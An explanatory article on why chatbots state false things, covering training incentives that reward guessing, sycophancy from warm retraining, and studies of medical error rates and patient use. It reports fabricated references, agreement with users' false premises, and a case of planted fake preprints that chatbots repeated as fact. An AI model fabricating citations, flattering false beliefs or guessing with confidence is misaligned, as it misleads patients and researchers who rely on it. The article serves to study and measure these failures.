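# False information from chatbots in medicine and research: its consequences, and whether users detect it

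## Why do chatbots state false things as fact?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions fluently, but some of their answers are false. A patient who asks about a drug can get the wrong dose, and a researcher who asks for sources can get a citation to a journal article that does not exist. False answers usually read just like true ones. Error rates in medicine and academic referencing vary widely with the model, the question and the date of the test, and the harm also depends on whether the reader notices the error.

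A chatbot runs on a large language model (usually just "model"), which developers train to predict what comes next in a text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, often a word or part of a word. The software picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred such steps. Unless the developer has added a search tool, no step checks the text against a record of facts.

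Chatbots are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text doesn't label statements as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. In post-training, developers adjust the model, often by having people rate its answers, until it works as an assistant instead of just continuing text.

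Good wording is weak evidence that a chatbot's statement is true. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in almost every sentence, and a large model learns them nearly perfectly. A date of birth or a page number follows no pattern. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to tell a pet's birthday from a photograph. A model that lacks the date can still write a grammatical sentence with a date in it. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, Dan Klein, a UC Berkeley professor who also co-founded an AI company, calls such models "plausibility engines".

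### Five kinds of error

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, apparently without web search (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). All three were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that it was an investment fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek each gave a different expansion.

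A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports what three chatbots answered in May 2025, without searching the web, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, year and university. ChatGPT named the right university, but all three got the title and year wrong. The dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from 2001.

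An unsupported citation is harder to catch, because the work is real but does not support the claim. For example, a chatbot might cite a real trial of a blood-pressure drug as proof that the drug prevents dementia, when the trial never measured dementia. The title, journal and link are all correct, so only someone who opens the trial will find the problem.

An omission can be harmful even when every sentence in the text is true. Axios describes a 2026 Yale School of Medicine study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out how long the patient had had symptoms. A two-day headache can need quite different care from a two-month one, but a note that leaves out the duration has no visible error.

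The remaining error is agreement with a user's false premise. This is a form of what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives the example of a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. One version of a model corrects the user, while another sympathises and agrees.

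"Hallucination" is the common word for output that is false or has no source but reads like fact. The word is disputed because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, the fault has little in common with human perceptual experience. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses more narrowly, for arbitrary answers that change when the same question is asked again.

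### The argument that training rewards guessing

The most influential recent explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. They circulated it in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The first half of the explanation is about pretraining, and it applies even when the training text contains no errors.

Imagine a test that mixes valid statements with random false ones, half and half, and asks for each whether it is valid. Any language model can sit this test: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off, and reject it otherwise. A model that hardly ever generated falsehoods would therefore also be good at sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Turn this around, and wherever the sorting is hard, generation has to go wrong as well. The theorem reads:

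error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid answers and E is the set of plausible wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right (a birthday has 364 wrong dates). The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. Calibration is the match between stated or perceived confidence and how often the answer is right. For example, if a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with badly scaled probabilities would be worse at predicting its training text. This leaves an error rate that the model cannot avoid on facts that follow no pattern.

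For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, the lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate is roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss country capitals, which appear many times.

These causes do not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. The two results seem to differ mainly because the proof counts any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues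 treat "I don't know" as a valid answer.

The second half of the argument is about why chatbots don't abstain (decline to answer or say they don't know) more often. Developers compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, while abstaining scores 0. A guess never scores worse than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right, so a developer who tunes a model for the score will end up with one that guesses.

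If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. Abstaining still scores 0, so it is the better choice. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and a wrong answer loses L points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above this chance of being right | Expected score of a guess at 30% |
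|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

(The 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. Its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

OpenAI reported results for two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, without specifying whether they could search the web. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, despite its giving almost three times as many false answers. Kalai and colleagues found that, of ten influential benchmarks, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives a little.

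Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust. In their *Nature* paper, they tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at default settings. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing. This is a strong sign that these models, which were among the leading ones in late 2025, were overconfident. Developers might hesitate to fix this because reducing errors can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers generated two answers to each ordinary question and withheld the answer if the two disagreed, GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% to 14% of questions, going by the published scores, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%.

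Training experiments support the idea that incentives matter. *TruthRL* (2025) replaces the usual right-or-wrong reward with one that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer, which makes the model more likely to abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before it was trained with a reward for factual correctness. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test set and 27.5% in another, mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

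However, a fixed penalty for wrong answers can drive a model to abstain on nearly everything before it has learned which questions it can answer, as *KARL* (2026) found in experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty also suits only one level of risk. A model should need more confidence to answer a question about drug doses than one in a pub quiz, but changing that threshold generally requires retraining the model.

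### What the argument leaves unexplained

In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the 2025 paper of the same name, which he co-wrote, as "entirely theoretical". The paper proves that guessing maximises a certain kind of score, but it does not show that this scoring made any particular chatbot guess.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came closer to a direct test, for fabricated references. The study put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some only pretrained and others at various stages of post-training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the pretrained ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. However, the results did not support a prediction Naboulsi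 made before collecting data, that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest. His verdict is "possibly, but not proven". The results would also fit a more ordinary explanation, that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, including instructions to supply citations.

References pose another problem for the theory. Published works tend to appear many times in training text, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so a theory that attributes errors to facts seen only once predicts few false references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references have nevertheless been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles, much as it is badly suited to counting letters. (Asked in 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered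 2 or 3 in ten trials; the model processes tokens, not letters.) Their suggestion about storage is plausible, but it does not follow from the original theory.

The choice between answering and abstaining also does little to explain omissions, or citations of real papers that do not support the claim. It does not fully explain sycophancy either, for which the most likely additional cause is the preferences of human raters in post-training. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn a higher rating for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* traces sycophancy to the same process, in which treating the user as right is an easy way to seem helpful. If ratings can shape how a model handles facts, perhaps a seemingly cosmetic change, such as a friendlier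 tone, can too.

### Models retrained to sound warm

Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tested this in a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They retrained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Each original model and its warm version answered the same questions, apparently without web search. The questions came from tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The medical set, MedQA, comes from medical exams and relies heavily on clinical vignettes, which are short patient cases that test a diagnosis or decision.

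The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the test. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* both give a rise of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worst combinations of model and question.

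In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the accuracy gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm such beliefs. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, an original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin, while its warm version replied that many believe he "did indeed escape" and pointed to declassified documents. In a medical example, a warm model entertained the hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack.

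Retraining can damage a model whatever the new style, so the Oxford team also retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and concise. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' replies were also shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in their error rate to 6.99 points.

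In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) doubt that a warmer tone is the main reason accuracy fell. They retrained three models, including the Llama-3.1-8B that the Oxford team had used, on a much larger set of the same kind of conversations. They also retrained the models on the original replies with no change of tone, a control that the Oxford study lacked. This control lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the misconceptions test from 0.74 to 0.65, the same score as the warm version. When they chose training examples that resembled the test questions, warm retraining left the score at 0.74. They attribute most of the decline to the mismatch between conversational training data and factual tests.

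However, their own figures do not fully rule out warmth as a cause. Llama scored 0.50 on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Its score fell to 0.27 after uniformly warm retraining on the better-matched data, but only to 0.42 after retraining with a tone suited to each task. The uniformly warm version did worse than the other in all three models. Warmth therefore looks like one cause among several, and the 7.43-point figure comes from one method of retraining applied to models that developers have since replaced. Commercial developers use more elaborate methods, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the effect in real products could be smaller or larger.

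### Confidence, trust and web search

Users see a chatbot's prose but not the probabilities behind it. The prose is a less reliable guide to accuracy than the probabilities, since a chatbot can sound as assured when it guesses as when it states a well-supported fact. Post-training can make the probabilities less reliable too. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but noticeably less so after post-training, according to OpenAI measurements that Kalai and colleagues reprint.

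Users tend to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, which is called automation bias. For example, a pharmacist who has the correct dose written down might change it because the software suggested another. Better models may even make this bias worse, because people who rarely see an error have little reason to keep checking. An Axios article raises this concern about chatbots in general. Knowing the subject does not reliably protect people either. According to the same article, *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, contained several made-up or misattributed quotations.

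Web search can prevent some of these errors, because the chatbot looks up pages before it answers instead of relying on training alone. A birthday that appeared once in the training text, or never, may be easy to find online, and the reader can check the linked page. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. They also warn that the incentive to guess remains, because when a search finds nothing useful, a guess scores better than an abstention under ordinary scoring. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study that still found error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that query a database of case law before answering.

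Search also changes which errors a reader should expect. A chatbot that works from retrieved pages is less likely to invent a title, but it can still misread a page, rely on a bad one, or cite a good one for a claim it does not make. These errors can produce unsupported citations instead of fabricated references. Search cannot supply the symptom duration missing from an AI-drafted clinical note, because that information has to come from the patient.

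## How often are chatbots' medical answers wrong?

Published failure rates for chatbots' medical answers range from about 3% to more than 80%. This range has as much to do with differences between the tests as with differences between the chatbots. Some researchers ask short factual questions, others ask for a full treatment plan, and others include a false statement in the question to see whether the chatbot points it out. Researchers also define failure differently. One team counts any misleading sentence, while another counts only advice that could seriously injure a patient.

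### Questions that invite misinformation

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 health questions, with ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots apparently answered without web search. The team chose subjects where misinformation is common and worded the questions to push chatbots towards it, according to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026). The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives two examples: whether 5G causes cancer, and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The second question assumes that raw milk has health benefits, so a good answer has to correct the user first.

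Two experts in each subject rated the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They called an answer problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional advice could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or be harmed. They scored accuracy and completeness, and looked for false balance, where an answer presents scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible. They rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) breaks this down into 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

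The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Health agencies publish a great deal of plain guidance on vaccines and cancer, which may be part of the reason. Differences between the chatbots were smaller. ScienceAlert gives problematic rates of 58% for Grok, 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. (BMJ's release describes Grok's 58% as "highly" problematic, which is probably a slip.)

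Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. They usually asked for a list, while closed questions had a set of predefined responses, often with one correct answer. The length of the lists could explain some of the difference. If each item has a 5% chance of being bad advice, independently of the others, a list of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one bad item.

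Chatbots refused to answer only twice in 250 attempts. Both refusals came from Meta AI, one on anabolic steroids and the other on alternative cancer treatments. The remaining answers were confident, with few caveats. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports that Daneshjou and colleagues at Stanford found that medical disclaimers in chatbots' answers became significantly less common between 2022 and 2025.

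Tiller's team acknowledges that most real questions are not designed to make a chatbot fail, so the 49.6% figure may overstate how often people get bad answers. Draelos and colleagues used patients' requests for medical advice instead, and found lower rates. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the share of problematic answers in that study ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o.

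A narrow test of 2026 models found even fewer errors. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 44 answers about a wrist injury, 11 each from ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity. Eight answers (18.2%), all from Copilot and Gemini, contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. The absence of errors from ChatGPT and Perplexity is weak evidence that they are reliable, because a chatbot that makes a mistake in one answer out of ten would still give 11 answers without a mistake about 31% of the time.

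### Harm from what the advice leaves out

*First, do NOHARM*, a benchmark first posted in December 2025 and since updated with 2026 models, measures the potential harm from omissions as well as from bad advice. Its 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. The researchers changed details so that nobody could identify the patients.

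To build the marking scheme, the team had eight models propose actions a doctor might take in each case, sensible or not, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to the emergency department. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 actions. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A good answer should include actions rated 7 or higher and avoid those rated 3 or lower. An answer could cause severe harm if it leaves out an action that all three doctors rated 9, or recommends one that all three rated 1.

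The team tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Answers could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and this share was larger for weaker models.

Two models disagreed severely about the case of a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma, who had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the next infusion more slowly, after drugs to prevent a reaction. Both answers are fluent and detailed, so a patient would have little basis for choosing between them.

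The benchmark's main score gives more weight to serious errors. A mild harm counts 1, a moderate harm 8 and a severe harm 24. Suppose a patient needs five things done, and the harm from omitting them would be severe for two, moderate for one and mild for two. Their total weight is 24 + 24 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 58. A chatbot that recommends four of the five, but misses one of the two most important, covers a weight of 34, or 59% of the total. If it recommends nothing inappropriate, its precision is 100%. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

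2 × 1 × 0.59 / (1 + 0.59) ≈ 0.74

The same answer would have scored four out of five on a simple count of actions and passed a check for false statements.

Several features of the grading could make these rates too high. An automated grader built from Gemini models often counts an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it. Many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might arrange anyway. The specialists who rated the actions mostly work in academic hospitals, where practice can differ from elsewhere. However, the grader agreed with doctors about as closely as doctors agreed with one another, so careless marking is unlikely to explain the results. *First, do NOHARM* warns that its rates describe this set of cases and not how often patients come to harm.

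Even the worst model did better than doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases because these patients needed care. The study also included 101 generalist doctors. Those using GPT-5.4 scored higher than those using conventional resources, but lower than many of the AI systems working alone.

The clinical tools outperformed the general models. Search may have helped prevent harm, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the tools also differ in the instructions their developers give them. General models did best when the researchers asked for a complete answer, while many of the clinical tools did better without that request, probably because their built-in instructions already covered it.

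### False details in the question

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested how chatbots handle mistakes such as typing errors in doctors' notes and test names that patients misremember. They wrote 300 medical queries, each containing one invented term, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). A chatbot failed if it treated the invented term as real, for example by explaining what an abnormal neurostatin result means.

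The study, published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, tested six models, apparently without web search. GPT-4o did best, failing 53% of the time. The worst, a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one), failed more than 80% of the time, according to Medical Economics (2025).

The researchers then repeated the test with a line added to the prompt saying that the information might be inaccurate. GPT-4o's rate fell to 23%. Across the models, the added line cut errors "nearly in half", according to Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

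In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a newer model, GPT-5. Without the caution, it accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, a higher rate than in the earlier test. The caution reduced this to 7.67%, which was lower than the earlier rate with a caution.

| Model | Accepted the invented detail | With a caution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
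| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 could evidently avoid most of these errors, but by default it went along with the user. This looks more like sycophancy than a gap in medical knowledge. Alternatively, the caution may have made GPT-5 more likely to question any unfamiliar term, including real ones. A test that mixed invented diseases with rare real ones would distinguish between the two explanations.

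The 65% figure applies only to questions that contain an invented term, so the test is useful for finding this weakness but gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter it. If one medical question in a hundred contained such a term, the weakness would cause errors in about 0.65% of answers.

Models can also invent a finding when the evidence is missing. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, July 2026) describes an experiment that gave Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini medical questions that depended on a missing image. In 18% of cases, the models gave a diagnosis based on assumptions about the patient's demographic group, when they should have abstained or asked for the image.

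Researchers at Mount Sinai also tested whether models accept false advice that sounds medically normal. They used real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added to each, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by doctors. They altered one note to recommend that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

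Models accepted mistakes in discharge notes more often than mistakes in social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that models were generally better at spotting a false claim when the prompt backed it with an explicit logical fallacy than when the wording was neutral. Models may therefore be most likely to accept a false claim written in the calm, impersonal style of a hospital note. Larger models tended to be better at resisting false claims, with exceptions.

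*The Lancet Digital Health* published this study in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's release, it covered nine models and more than a million prompts, but a summary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The finding is most relevant to hospital software that summarises records, because an error is more likely to reach a patient if a model copies it from one note into the next.

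### The invented disease "bixonimania"

In the Mount Sinai tests, the falsehood was in the prompt. A researcher named Osmanovic Thunström instead put one on the internet to see whether chatbots would pick it up. The falsehood was a made-up disease called bixonimania, along with an invented researcher who studied it and an invented university where that researcher worked. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that a named person at a credible institution makes a claim look more reliable. Mentions on blogs and social media also made it seem that several sources agreed.

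The main fake evidence planted for the invented disease was two reports on a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. Chatbots soon began to describe the disease as real, and Microsoft's Copilot was doing so by April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. Osmanovic Thunström had not expected preprints to have so much influence. The server has since removed both reports.

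According to AI Central, an article in the medical journal *Cureus* also cited the fake preprints about the disease, and the journal retracted the article after *Nature* made inquiries. Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who let AI tools compile their citations and do not check them.

The chatbots repeated a false source about bixonimania rather than making the condition up. Web search offers little protection against that error because a search can find the false source too, and a reader who followed the link would have found what looked like a scientific paper. The risk is probably highest for rare or new conditions, where a few planted pages can be most of what is available, whereas a hoax about diabetes would compete with an enormous number of accurate pages.

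The bixonimania story is an anecdote, though, and gives no error rate. A widely shared thread in May 2026 claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the condition, but AI Central points out that 40 million is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions of all kinds people ask ChatGPT each day. The test also can't be cleanly repeated with the same name, because bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page.

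### Strong diagnosis, weaker triage

Some AI systems do very well at diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist doctors. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while the doctors, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

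These results are compatible with the high failure rates in other tests. A case from a medical journal has a known answer, and the facts needed to reach it are available on request and contain no planted errors, such as a false blood test. The score also depends only on the final diagnosis, whereas NOHARM marked everything a doctor should do next. A system could name the disease correctly and still leave out a vital follow-up test.

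The comparison with doctors also needs care, because the journal's hardest cases are far from everyday general practice, and a generalist would usually refer such a patient to a specialist. The emergency cases are closer to normal work, and MAI-DxO's lead there was smaller but still large, at 33 percentage points instead of 47. A fair judgment of AI's errors should take into account how often doctors are wrong on the same cases.

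Triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care, is a different skill. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that can draw on a user's medical records. The following month, researchers at Mount Sinai published the first independent safety evaluation of it in *Nature Medicine* (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of serious emergencies, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026). Of the people who were safe, it wrongly told 64.8% to seek immediate care.

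To fix both faults, the service needs to get better at telling people with emergencies from healthy people. Making it more cautious would catch more emergencies but also send even more healthy people to hospital. Alerts for suicide risk had a similar problem, sometimes appearing in lower-risk scenarios and failing to appear in higher-risk ones.

### Comparing the rates

| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rate | Systems tested |
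|---|---|---|---|
| Tiller and colleagues, questions that invite misinformation (BMJ) | Answer could lead a layperson to harm or useless treatment | 49.6% of answers | Five chatbots, February 2025 |
| Wrist injury questions | Any inaccurate or misleading statement | 18.2% of answers | ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot, Perplexity |
| *First, do NOHARM* | Potential for severe harm | 2.9% to 24.6% of cases | 20 general models and four clinical tools, 2026 |
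| Invented medical detail (Omar and colleagues) | Model accepts or elaborates on the detail | 65% of runs | GPT-5, 2025 |
| Triage (Digital Health) | Emergency rated as less urgent than it is | 52% of emergencies | ChatGPT Health, early 2026 |
| Microsoft's very hard cases | Wrong final diagnosis | 17% of cases | MAI-DxO, 2026 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different denominators. Tiller's team counted answers to provocative questions, Omar's team counted runs that contained an invented detail, and the triage figure covers only people who were seriously ill. None of these rates measures how likely a patient is to get a wrong answer. To estimate that, researchers would need experts to grade a random sample of real medical conversations.

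A single rate also doesn't show how serious the errors are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) make this objection in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models on 100 orthodontic questions. A hallucination rate counts a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol equally, although a clinician who relied on the protocol could injure someone. By the same reasoning, the 18.2% of wrist answers with a misleading statement may matter less than a severe-harm rate of 2.9%.

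### The age of the evidence

Most published tests describe models that their developers have already replaced. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 published evaluations of language models, many of them medical, and measured the time from the release of the newest model tested to publication. The median was 474 days, or almost 16 months. It rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. Of the 2026 publications whose newest model had a successor that Gabashvili could identify, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

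Slow peer review only partly explains why published studies test old models. Among journal articles with usable records, the newest model tested was already a median of 299 days old when the manuscript reached the journal, and publication took another 137 days. For preprints, the median was 218 days. Gabashvili also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of 5,343 papers on generative AI in medicine, which found a median model age of 14.2 months.

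The most rigorous medical studies tend to test the oldest models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research. The average gap between a model's release and a study's publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median randomised trial tested a model 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Half of the randomised trials that named a model did not specify its version.

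Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of model, though trials also take a long time. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, often GPT-3.5 or an unspecified "ChatGPT". Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs, although that group included only 22 trials. Researchers could reduce the problem by designing trials that let them replace the model partway through.

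Error rates from older studies are not necessarily too high for newer models. Newer models make fewer errors on many tests, but GPT-5 accepted invented details more often than GPT-4o did. Gabashvili likewise warns against assuming that a successor performs better on the task in question, or that the earlier finding no longer holds.

The evidence from recent models is strongest for the potential for severe harm through omission, because the NOHARM researchers ran their benchmark on systems from 2026. The triage errors also come from a 2026 product. The invented-term result has been reproduced on one later model, GPT-5, but that model dates from August 2025. Nobody appears to have put Tiller's 50 questions to 2026 models. The wrist study is more recent, but its questions were not designed to mislead, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 49.6% to 18.2% comes from better models and how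 much from easier questions.

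## Can patients recognise a wrong answer, and what happens when they do not?

In most of the tests described so far, a researcher typed in a complete question and experts graded the reply. A person at home with a bad headache also has to decide which symptoms to mention, which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe, and whether to call an ambulance or go to bed. A model can name the right condition when tested alone and still leave that person no better off.

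### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Each participant read one or two medical scenarios and answered as though the symptoms were their own. The ten scenarios ranged from hay fever and a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and a bleed around the brain. In one, the participant is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema.

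Participants first had to choose which of five levels of care they needed: self-care at home, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They then had to name every medical condition they considered relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Participants got credit for the second task if they named at least one condition on that list.

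The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which model they had. Command R+ searched the web before answering, while the other two apparently did not. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group produced 600 responses.

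The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when they were given the full scenarios without a human user. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were significantly higher, at 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of its responses included one. Control participants were also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had flagged.

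The models alone chose the correct level of care in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Random guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

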